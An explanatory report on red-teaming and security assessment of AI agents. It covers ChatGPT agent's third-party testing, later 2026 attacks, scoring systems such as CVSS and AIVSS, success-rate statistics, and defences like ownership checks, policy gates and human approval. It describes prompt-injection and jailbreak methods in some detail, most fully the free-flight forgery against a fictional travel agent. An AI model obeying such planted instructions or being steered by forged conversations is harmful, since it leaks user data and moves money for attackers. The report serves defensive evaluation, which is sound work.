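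OpenAI describes the same system as defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get past every layer. Its own measurements give some support to FAR.AI's concern. On difficult prompts written by biosafety experts, the model answered safely 87.9% of the time through its training alone. On another difficult set, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have flagged. If the two failed independently at these rates, about 2% of such attempts would get past both, but their failures may well coincide because an attacker can design one disguise to fool both models. The reasoning monitor also checks only what the fast classifier flags, and the classifier missed 4% of biology-related content in OpenAI's test.

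Forty hours is a short time to look for a complete bypass. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that the group fully bypassed all the real-time safeguards of GPT-5, which OpenAI released the month after ChatGPT agent, and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. FAR.AI still rated GPT-5's safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. The result is a reason not to infer much from the word "partial", though it doesn't show that anyone could have fully bypassed ChatGPT agent's safeguards.

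### UK AISI's rounds of attack and repair

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for much longer and had far better access. From May 2025 it tested prototypes of the biological safeguards for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers its internal policy on biological misuse, models with some guardrails removed, and the monitors' written reasoning. It also turned off individual protections so the testers could examine the others separately, and disabled account bans.

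The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. They started with o3 and an older set of safeguards. By the release, they had found seven universal attacks over four rounds. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them and said that it would send UK AISI the updated system for further tests. At launch, it could not yet report that the same testers had retested the final version.

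Testing continued after the launch, and by September UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained classifiers on the jailbreaks, corrected faults in how it enforced its policies, and changed product settings that had let harmful content in or out unmoderated. UK AISI found some of these gaps only because it tested the complete product as well as the model's answers.

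According to OpenAI, UK AISI considers the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start of testing. The testers could still find universal attacks towards the end, but these required sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would be banned before finishing. UK AISI could not test this directly because OpenAI had switched off the bans. In a separate trial, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic to its human reviewers, who banned the testers' accounts. The trial does not show how well the reviewers would pick out a few attackers among millions of ordinary users.

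An ordinary attacker may be unable to find a jailbreak that testers developed while reading the monitor's reasoning. But if testers with this privileged access fail to find a jailbreak, that is stronger evidence of security than if testers who can see only a chat window fail to find one.

Testing before release also means testing an unfinished product. SecureBio found that the agent's behaviour apparently changed partway through an assessment of its knowledge of dangerous biology. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and its scores on some tests fell below o3's.

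*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that because testers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI then fixed them, nobody knows how hard it is to find new ones. UK AISI's later rounds partly answer this, since the testers attacked repaired versions and found the work harder. OpenAI has not published how many hours each new attack took, which would have shown how much harder the work became. On release day, OpenAI launched a public programme to find more vulnerabilities, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which asks researchers for one jailbreaking prompt that gets answers to all ten questions in a biological and chemical challenge.

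### What the public can check

Nearly every figure on this testing comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI helped to identify security issues, but it gives no numbers and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but leaves the developers to report the findings. FAR.AI's newsletter for that quarter describes its work on GPT-5 and does not mention ChatGPT agent.

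Both institutes directed readers to OpenAI's account, so they presumably had no serious objection to it. But outsiders have no transcripts or retest results for checking OpenAI's claims that the repairs worked and the safeguards improved.

The scattered reporting has also led to mistakes. VentureBeat described the 16 biosafety experts as security researchers and attributed FAR.AI's 40 hours of testing to them. It presented the model's prompt-injection scores as improvements that followed the red team's discoveries, but the lower scores were from Operator with GPT-4o. It left out the scores of Operator with o3, which did better than ChatGPT agent on two of the three tests VentureBeat listed. The AI Agent Index, a public record of what developers disclose, names only SecureBio under third-party testing in its *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

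Testers who cooperate with a developer can still publish their findings. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch, and Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) described the results ten months after the April 2025 audit. The testers showed how a web page could make Comet's assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of the page. One attack used a fake warning and worked only while its text contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent. A product could therefore pass a retest that used slightly different wording even if its developer had fixed nothing.

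### Tests of released agents in 2026

The closest recent counterpart to CAISI's attack also combined a conventional flaw with an instruction to a model. *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports how the security company Zenity attacked OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which employees can build and connect to their company's email, files and chat. The conventional flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

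The page for building agents accepted a prompt in its web address and carried it out as soon as the page loaded. An employee who clicked an attacker's link would start building an agent without typing anything. The attacker's prompt connected every app the employee had already authorised, turned off requests for approval and scheduled the agent to run every hour. It also started the agent immediately in preview mode, which acted on the employee's real accounts. From then on, the agent checked the employee's inbox for instructions from the attacker and emailed back the results.

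CAISI's attack gave control of one session, whereas this agent would have kept running on its schedule. It also bypassed a protection that OpenAI had carefully tested in 2025, when ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. Such tests can show whether the model asks when it should, but not that an attacker can change the setting that makes an agent ask.

Zenity's attack relied on features that ordinary customers could see, so finding it did not require the early access CAISI had. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026, and in July Zenity released a two-part report explaining the mechanism, so outsiders can learn much more about this flaw than about the two from 2025. The Hacker News does not give a success rate to compare with CAISI's 50%.

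Salt Labs, another security research group, tested the agent Manus through its connection to Gmail, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus recognised an ordinary hidden instruction in an email and warned the user. The researchers could tell from the warning that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safeguard stopped it. They then disguised harmless code in an unusual notation. Manus ran the code on its server while trying to decode the email, and warned the user only afterwards. SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation* reports that Meta fixed the flaw through its bug bounty programme. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them by attacking Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

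In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with more developers and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI's own *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. The contest used staged scenarios, so it could not have uncovered faults in a product's own software like those CAISI found in ChatGPT agent.

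OpenAI meanwhile does more of this testing itself. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that it trained to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the company reported in August 2026 that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, and attacks hidden in outside content 3.77% of the time. Both rates are far below the 33% failure rate in the hardest test of 2025, but OpenAI used different attacks, so the difference does not measure how much the agents have improved.

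## How the assessments measure and report what they find

The assessments differ in who ran them, which attacker they assumed and which defences were switched on:

| Test | Initiated by | Target built by | Testers' access | Assumed attacker | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera on two Rasa agents | Rasa | Rasa | Chat, and apparently the agents' design | Customer | Off |
| DeepKeep on Milliman's travel assistant | Milliman | Milliman | Public endpoint | Customer | Topic filter on |
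| Unit 42 on CrewAI and AutoGen | Unit 42 | Unit 42 | Full | Customer, or author of a web page | None reported |
| Nguyen and Husain on the same frameworks | The researchers | The researchers | Full | User, or author of a news article | None reported |
| Suwansathit and colleagues on OpenClaw's code | The researchers | OpenClaw project | Source code and advisories | Varies by flaw | Not applicable |
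| Wang and colleagues on OpenClaw and variants | The researchers | OpenClaw project and five companies | The running products | Mostly the user | Each product's own |
| Shan and colleagues on OpenClaw | The researchers | OpenClaw project | Full | Mostly the user | Approval layer off, then on |
| Varonis on Dialogflow CX | Varonis | Google | Its own cloud project | Someone who may edit one agent | Not applicable |
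| CAISI on ChatGPT agent | CAISI and OpenAI | OpenAI | Early access, then the public product | Author of planted content | On |
| UK AISI on ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards | UK AISI and OpenAI | OpenAI | Internal policies and the monitor's reasoning | User seeking help with a weapon | On, with some removed for testing |

They also differ in what they count and publish:

| Test | Measure | Repetitions | Retest | Material published |
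|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Severity rating | Not reported | None reported | Full report, code of both agents |
| DeepKeep | Examples by type of risk | Not reported | With DeepKeep's firewall added | Example conversations |
| Unit 42 | Whether each attack can work | Not reported | None reported | Code, datasets and prompts |
| Nguyen and Husain | "Refusal rate" | One outcome per combination | None reported | Prompts and results |
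| Suwansathit and colleagues | Number and type of advisories | Not applicable | Old and repaired code compared | Analysis of public advisories |
| Wang and colleagues | Attack success rate | Probably one run per case | None reported | Rates by category, examples |
| Shan and colleagues | Share of attacks blocked | One run per setting | None reported | Results by model |
| Varonis | A working attack | Not reported | None reported | How the attack works |
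| CAISI | Attack success rate | Not published | None reported | OpenAI's summary |
| UK AISI | Number of universal jailbreaks | Several rounds | Yes, on repaired versions | OpenAI's summary |

Most of the measures in these assessments are severity ratings, scores for software flaws, or attack success rates. The measures differ so much that nobody can use the results to rank the products.

### Severity ratings

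A severity rating is a tester's judgement of how much harm a flaw could cause. It often omits the attack's success rate, so an attack that works once in 200 conversations can get the same High rating as one that works every time. That is reasonable when a single success would expose every customer's records. But an operator with ten High findings and time to fix three also needs to know how easily someone could repeat each attack.

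Readers also need definitions of the ratings and a list of what the testers tried. Lakera's Rasa assessment does not define its ratings. Its method lists six kinds of attack, but it assigns no finding to two of them: slipping malicious content into otherwise legitimate replies, and using an agent's autonomy to make an attack persist or spread. Readers cannot tell whether the testers tried these attacks and failed or never tried them.

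A tester's judgement can cover harms that a technical score would miss. Milliman recounts that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a bereavement fare that its chatbot had invented, even though the case involved no attacker and no software flaw in the usual sense.

### CVSS and injected instructions

Security advisories usually carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. The assessor picks one of a few set values for each property of a flaw, and a formula converts these values into a score from 0 to 10.

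OWASP gives a worked example in its proposed scoring system for agents. An attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation, until it gives inaccurate answers. These are the main inputs in version 4.0 of CVSS, with the values OWASP chose:

| Input | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physical contact | Network |
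| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get around defences | High |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on particular conditions in the target | None |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | Active |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Low, low, none |
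| Impact on other systems | The same three losses elsewhere | None |

The resulting score is 2.1 (Low), but one of the inputs seems wrong. OWASP set user interaction to "active" because the attacker must hold a conversation, but this input is meant to describe interaction by people other than the attacker. Changing it to "none" would raise the score to about 6.3 (Medium).

CVSS works best for a defect that behaves the same way every time, such as a missing permission check. An injected instruction may work on one try and fail on the next, and CVSS has no input for a success rate. Its attack complexity input has only two values, so an injection that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds once in a thousand tries could get the same score.

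The impact of an injection also depends on what the developer has connected to the agent. A planted sentence can do much more harm if the agent can send email than if it has no tools. Version 4.0 helps by scoring the effects on other systems separately, and OWASP advises assessors to include everything the agent can reach through its tools or other agents. Assessors can do this for a particular deployment, but for a framework they would have to guess what developers will build on it.

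Even conventional flaws can get conflicting scores, as did one of the flaws Cyera found in OpenClaw. If assessors published the inputs they chose with each score, readers could see where two assessors disagreed.

### OWASP's proposed score for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Its project team released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

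The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The increase, or uplift, is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

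The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

In the example, the ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With weak defences, the final score is 7.1, which is rated High. OWASP concludes that when the uplift exceeds the original score, developers should limit the agent itself instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This advice is useful because the CVSS score alone would put the problem near the bottom of the list.

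The formula has several weaknesses. OWASP argues that an agent's unpredictability calls for assessing probability, but the formula doesn't include a measured success rate. It also weights all ten factors equally. The assistant in the example scores zero for tools but still reaches High, largely because it understands natural language, remembers conversations and is hard to inspect. OWASP's ten worked examples illustrate serious risks, and all are rated High or Critical. A company whose real findings were distributed this way would learn little from the ratings about which to fix first.

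If an assessor judges the defences against a flaw to be strong, its score is multiplied by a mitigation factor of 0.67. The score before mitigation cannot exceed 10, so the final score is at most 6.7, which is Medium and below the top two bands. This applies even to a flaw that CVSS scores at 10, although OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. It also warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

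### Success rates and repeated attempts

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers try and what they count as success. Testers can raise the rate by including easy attacks, and lower it by counting only attacks that cause the final harm. This is partly why three studies of OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 reported very different rates.

Reported success rates also depend on how testers combine repeated runs. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least two of three runs. Under that rule, an attack that works one time in five has about a 10% chance of counting as a success, but an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once 49% of the time.

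If an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reported a 3.77% success rate for attacks hidden in outside content against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

If testers make 50 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 5.8%, and dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 6%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring the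 bound below 1%.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects the next. The first assumption fails if some attacks always work and others never do. An average of 2% could mean that each of 100 attacks works 2% of the time, or that two of them work every time and the other 98 never work. In the second case, anyone who knows either of the two working attacks will always succeed.

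NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, software for building and testing agents, includes red-teaming tools that Lakera contributed. For each attack scenario, the toolkit reports the success rate and the mean, lowest and highest risk scores. It also plots the results to show whether the agent fails consistently or only sometimes.

Adaptive attackers violate the second assumption because they learn from each refusal. Lakera's testers, for example, used Chinese to fit an instruction within the Rasa agent's character limit. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of an open-source agent and use only the attack that worked, so the first attempt against the real target may succeed. The 6% bound therefore applies only to attempts like the 50 that the testers made, and is little guide to methods they did not think of.

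Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. An operator may ban a user after several suspicious messages, well before the hundredth attempt. Bans work less well against instructions planted on a web page, because the attacker has no account to ban and gets another attempt each time an agent visits the page.

### What automated tools add

Automated tools make it practical to run hundreds of attempts and to repeat them after every update, but their results depend on the data they can access and the criteria they use to count an attack as successful.

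AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from Tencent, uses a different method for each part of an agent. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules check for known flaws in more than 75 AI software components, language models audit code and skills, a conversational attacker tests agents while they run, and a jailbreak test uses about 7,250 harmful prompts on the underlying model.

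The skill scanner has the clearest measurements. With nine models, it caught 94.9% to 99.7% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% to 18.7% of harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful skills caught with the share of flagged skills that were harmful, ranged only from 0.957 to 0.985, so it reflects little of the difference in false alarms.

The benchmark has 5,520 cases, but the published rates all match a test of 556 skills, 390 harmful and 166 harmless. Harmful skills would be much rarer in most marketplaces than in that test. If 5% of skills were harmful, about four in five alarms would be correct with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model with the fewest false alarms, and about one in five with GPT-5.5, the model with the most.

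The conversational attacker first asks what the agent can do, then runs four kinds of attack in parallel: data leaks, tool abuse, indirect injection and access to other people's data. It starts with mild requests and escalates when the agent refuses. It tests whether the agent can be made to fetch an internal address by using a page that contains a secret token, and counts a success only if the token appears in the reply. This check is much more reliable than asking another model whether the reply looks dangerous.

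However, the attacker stops testing for a type of flaw after one confirmed success, which saves money but gives no success rate. If the agent does not appear to have a capability, the tool sends at most one light probe, so it could miss a hidden capability. It also tests indirect injection by pasting a supposed document into the chat, but an agent might treat a file it opened itself differently. Yang and colleagues report no detection rates for this part of the tool.

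*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the AI security company Enkrypt AI that needs only a basic description of an agent to generate attacks. It produces 120 scenarios in each of seven risk areas, and each scenario lasts three to five turns. GPT-4o then answers five to seven yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the agent disclosed personal data without authorisation. The risk score is based on the share of violations, so a score of 65 does not mean that 65% of attacks succeeded.

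Kumar and colleagues tested a restaurant receptionist built on CrewAI and a stock adviser built on AutoGen, each with four models. The overall risk score was 29.49 for the receptionist and 40.53 for the adviser. They attribute such differences more to architecture than to the choice of model, and suggest that several agents working together give attackers more targets. But the two systems differ in purpose, tools and framework as well as in the number of agents, so the test cannot separate the effects of these differences. The choice of model made a large difference in at least one area, manipulative or deceptive behaviour, where the adviser scored 85 with GPT-4.1 nano and an average of 33 with the other three models.

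It is also unclear exactly what they tested. They say they used Unit 42's public investment assistant, but they describe a market analyst, a portfolio manager and a trading assistant, which are not the three agents in Unit 42's version.

The scoring has other weaknesses. In the stock adviser's access-control test, runtime errors with the model Kimi K2 counted as zero risk, and leaving that model out raises the average from 11.25 to 15. The researchers replaced scenarios that drew no worrying response from a baseline GPT-4 agent, so the scores describe attacks selected for their strength. Human reviewers checked only results above 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1, so they could catch false alarms but not most of the failures the judge missed. The published averages are also consistent with individual scores that are all multiples of five, which would be rare if each score were an average over 120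 scenarios. Kumar and colleagues did not test any defences.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, can run long adversarial conversations, disguise prompts and score thousands of replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) estimates that it covers more than 95% of core red-teaming work and 80% of testing agents through prompts, but only 40% of checking what an agent does. The industry group does not explain how it calculated these percentages, so they are best read as expert judgement.

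The lowest of the three estimates reflects PyRIT's main limitation for testing agents, which is that it records text replies but not tool calls, stored memory or messages between agents. An agent could delete a file and then refuse the request in its reply, or promise to delete the file and do nothing, and PyRIT would record only the reply.

The review includes a plan for two tests of 20 prompts each. The plan lists a 90% refusal rate for the test of false claims about the agent's memory and 95% for the test of requests to misuse tools. These figures may only be illustrations, because they appear under "expected output format" and running the plan is still listed as a next step. Both tests target a language model, not a working agent. The plan also sets a goal of fewer than 5% successful attacks, but 20 prompts are too few to establish this. Even if no attacks succeeded, the 95% upper confidence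 bound on the success rate would be about 14%, and bringing it below 5% would take 59 prompts with no successful attacks.

Lakera's tools for NeMo can measure an attack's effects at several points in an agent's workflow, which helps show where a planted instruction spread or was stopped. Lakera's published sample run, however, checked only the final reply of a retail agent with no added defences.

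### What a report needs to contain

To repeat a test or compare it with another, a reader needs:

- the versions of the model, framework and tools, with the system prompt, permissions and guardrails
- the attacker's assumed identity, access and knowledge of the system
- the attacks used, including those that failed, and the point where each entered the agent
- the rule for success, and the person, program or model that applied it
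- the number of attempts for each attack, with successes, refusals, blocked calls, errors and invented results counted separately
- logs of tool calls and any changes to records
- the agent's performance on ordinary tasks
- the results of any retest, with new attacks as well as the old ones
- the names of those who paid for the test, designed it and approved the text.

None of the assessments in the tables provides all of this. Some omissions are deliberate, because a complete set of prompts would help attackers while an agent remains vulnerable. Testers can still publish the number of attempts, how they defined success and the type of attack, and share the prompts with researchers who agree to keep them private.

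### Disclosure and certification

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the developer fixes it, and the two publish after users are protected. This suits software flaws with a clear owner, and Varonis and Zenity both published their findings only after the flaws were fixed.

The process is harder to apply to prompt injection. The same wording may work on models from several companies, so the finder may have to contact all of them. Each company can train its model to resist that wording, but a slight variation may still succeed, so publication may never become safe. Hosted agents create another difficulty because customers often cannot see which version they are using. If they received a notice with the dates of exposure and repair, they would at least know which logs to check.

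AIUC-1, a voluntary certification standard for AI agents, includes adversarial testing by outside parties. Huang announced that its backers co-published version 0.8 of AIVSS with OWASP, but certifiers may not use the score to decide who passes. A certificate can assure a buyer that someone outside the company tested the agent, but a later change of model, prompt or tool may invalidate the result. Buyers should therefore ask for the test report and its date as well as the certificate. If the report uses AIVSS, they should check the evidence for any defence rated strong, since that rating alone can lower a finding from Critical to Medium.

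## What a prototype lacks before it can serve real customers

An AI travel agent that issues a ticket only after payment needs a way to confirm that the customer has paid. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the language model decides this by reading the conversation. Amit works for the web security company Akamai, and his target, an agent called Varda, is fictional. Akamai apparently built a working demonstration, since Amit quotes prices and identifiers from Varda's sessions, but no airline or travel company ran it. He considers Varda's design representative of real systems.

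### A free flight

Varda's tools run on three servers, which handle flights, payments and email. In a normal booking, the model searches for flights, calls the payment tool and receives a transaction ID. It then passes that ID and the ID of the chosen flight offer to the booking tool. The system prompt includes an instruction not to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record.

The attacker first learns how the agent works by talking to it. Refusals reveal the payment rule, further questions reveal the tools' names and inputs, and one legitimate test booking shows what a payment result looks like. The attacker then finds a real flight priced at $602.24 and asks for its offer ID, which the website normally hides. The attacker pastes an invented payment result for that amount into the chat, followed by an invented reply from the agent acknowledging the payment. When the attacker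 asks for the ticket, the model finds a payment in the conversation and calls the booking tool with a false transaction ID. The flights server issues the ticket because its designers assumed the agent had checked the payment.

Now suppose the flights server looks up the transaction ID in the payments database, as Amit recommends. The attacker can still trick the model into calling the booking tool, but the server finds no payment and rejects the booking.

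Amit's summary gives the example of confirming that the ID exists, but that would not be enough. The attacker already has a genuine ID from the test booking, where the payment result showed $487.50, and could reuse it for the $602.24 flight. The server also has to check that the payment belongs to this customer, matches the price and has not already been used for another ticket. The refund tool needs a similar check, because an attacker could invent a cancellation as easily as a payment.

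### Forged conversations on live websites

Amit's attacker types the forgery into the chat window, so the attack works only if the model mistakes a customer's message for a tool's output. Many live websites make forgery easier. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight of them, which about 8,000 sites use, let the visitor's browser send the earlier conversation with each new message and never check whether the visitor has changed it. A visitor can therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies and, with seven of the eight plugins, add messages that reach the model labelled as the developer's.

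The researchers tried this on 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of the chatbots, and adding a forged system message first raised that to 56%.

*Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a test of the train operator's live chatbot by Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners. The server signed messages that passed its content filter but verified only the signature on the latest one. Donald could therefore send a harmless new message, alter the earlier ones and get the model to reveal its instructions. He did not reach any other customer's data, and City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that it stayed behind login barriers. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them.

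A developer can prevent this kind of forgery by keeping the conversation on the server or by verifying every message. Neither measure stops a customer from typing a false payment result, as Amit's attacker did, so the booking service still needs to check payments itself. The available defences are hard to compare because, according to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), nobody has published a test that measures their coverage, false alarms and overhead under the same conditions.

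### DeepKeep's nine findings

Milliman's Cornwall travel assistant also covered weather and destinations, and a supervising model divided each request among its tools. DeepKeep ran automated attacks at scale, and its researchers conducted the longer conversations manually. They tried to get the agent to go off topic, break its rules and reveal internal information.

Milliman lists nine findings, including the false records, the altered hotel table and the free night. After a polite follow-up question, the agent also revealed the database query and internal calls behind an answer. It gave out booking details for a "supposed" third party without verifying anything, though Milliman does not say whether this person was in the database. A request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall set off repeated tool calls until an outside service stopped accepting them. The agent declined to give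 the weather for a place outside its region, then gave it when the user connected the question to a trip to Cornwall. Milliman does not report the number of attempts for any of these attacks.

Milliman reports making only one change after the exercise, which was to add DeepKeep's firewall, and the firewall blocked 94% of attacks. Milliman does not report repeating the nine attacks or reducing what the tools could do. The firewall checked only the customer's message, so it could not have caught the false notice in the Newquay hotel's record. If each new wording had an independent 6% chance of getting past the firewall, an attacker who tried 50 wordings would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Milliman concludes that the agent needs further controls on tool calls and output, and continuous monitoring.

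### Identity and access to records

Unit 42's testers were able to read someone else's transaction because no program code checked that the record belonged to the customer who had logged in.

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) describes attacks on a finance assistant that the company had built for internal research. Testers presented a request as a forensic investigation, and the agent returned the balances and transaction histories of three other users. They also used a film role-play to make the agent move $440,000 across 88 wallets, and the logs showed that the balances had changed. The agent could run any database query the model wrote. An ownership check in one tool would not have helped much, because the model could have queried the same records through another. The developer would have had to enforce the check in the database or replace the open query tool with narrower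 ones.

Models are poor at enforcing limits on their own privileges. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose its steps as it went, and 79.05% when it made a plan first.

An ownership check does not stop attacks that use the customer's own permissions. If a customer's agent reads a malicious web page and follows its instructions, the check passes because the agent is allowed to open that customer's records. It also passes if someone logs in with the customer's stolen password. The check is also inconvenient, because customers must log in before the agent can look anything up, and someone has to maintain roles for staff who handle other people's accounts.

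### Checks inside each tool

Besides ownership, a tool has to check the other facts its action depends on, such as the payment in Varda's case. Developers can also add a gate that compares each call with the company's rules before it reaches a tool.

*NOMOS* (2026) presents software that turns a written policy into such a gate. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on two models succeeded 44% and 47% of the time without the gate and never with it. But the benchmark's score left out some damage. Attackers diverted payments to other payees the user already knew, and in nine test cases with one model, the agent carried out deletions ordered by an attacker. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the policy did not forbid.

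*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a similar defence, assuming the attacker already controlled the model. The tests inserted the malicious tool call directly, so the model had no chance to refuse. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, four of them because the policy was incomplete. Some of the failed attacks would have failed even without the defence because the data they needed was not available.

These results are much better than those of the models that checked their own actions, but they depend on people writing the right rules. A rule that allows payments only to known payees will also block a customer who wants to pay a new one, unless the developer adds another way to approve the payment. Each check against another system adds a short delay, and if the payments database is down, the agent cannot book flights.

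### Narrow credentials

By default, agents can call any of their tools at any time, with full access to the data behind them, according to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025). If Milliman's assistant had used a database account limited to reading hotel records and adding bookings, it could not have added a column, whatever DeepKeep's testers persuaded it to try.

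A developer can also limit the tools available for each task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences using published AgentDojo runs on 76 tasks. All of the runs used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
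|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| A model that selects the necessary tools in advance | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Without any defence, the agent completed 67.1% of the ordinary tasks. The classifier and tool selection stopped attacks about equally well, but the classifier made the agent much less useful. Tool selection also happens before the agent reads any outside content, so planted text cannot influence it.

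That advantage would be harder to keep in customer service. The tool selector in AgentDojo works from a description of the task, but a customer may ask about opening hours, then a refund, then a new booking, so the agent would have to select its tools again after reading outside text. Narrow credentials also cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the task requires. An attacker may still get a booking agent to add false bookings, because the agent needs the same tool to add real ones.

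### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox protects the host machine from code that the agent runs, but Unit 42's testers stole a cloud token without leaving the sandbox. Lynch and Harang advise developers to isolate code execution from sensitive data and from tools that use the network. Without network access, the testers' script could not have fetched the token or sent data to an outside server.

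The agent may still have other ways to send data out, such as its reply to the customer or an email tool. Code in the sandbox can also falsify the results it returns. On a hosted platform, the customer depends on the provider for isolation, as the Dialogflow CX flaw showed.

Network limits make an agent less useful because it cannot download a software package or check a live price unless someone has approved the address. Neither Unit 42 nor Nguyen and Husain compared the same agent with and without these limits, so their studies do not show how many attacks the limits would prevent.

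Some companies use a sandbox to give an agent more freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in production or in pilots with real users. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed workflow. That agent, which maintained infrastructure, worked in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass rigorous automated tests.

### Approval by a person

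A person can catch an action that satisfies every written rule but makes no sense, such as an unrequested payment to a familiar payee. The right person to ask depends on the attack. A customer whose agent has read a malicious web page would probably reject a payment they had not asked for. In the free-flight attack, the customer is the attacker and would confirm the booking, so only a staff member could usefully check it.

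The approval screen should show the actual tool call, because a misled model may describe it wrongly. The agent also must not be able to change the approval setting, as Zenity's attack on OpenAI's Workspace Agents showed.

Human review is expensive, and an agent's success rate is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *READY or Not* (2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and two universities, compared agents that performed almost equally well on their own. To meet the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and another needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews a day for a company handling 1,000 daily cases. The study measured ordinary mistakes, so it does not show how well reviewers would recognise an attack designed to look routine.

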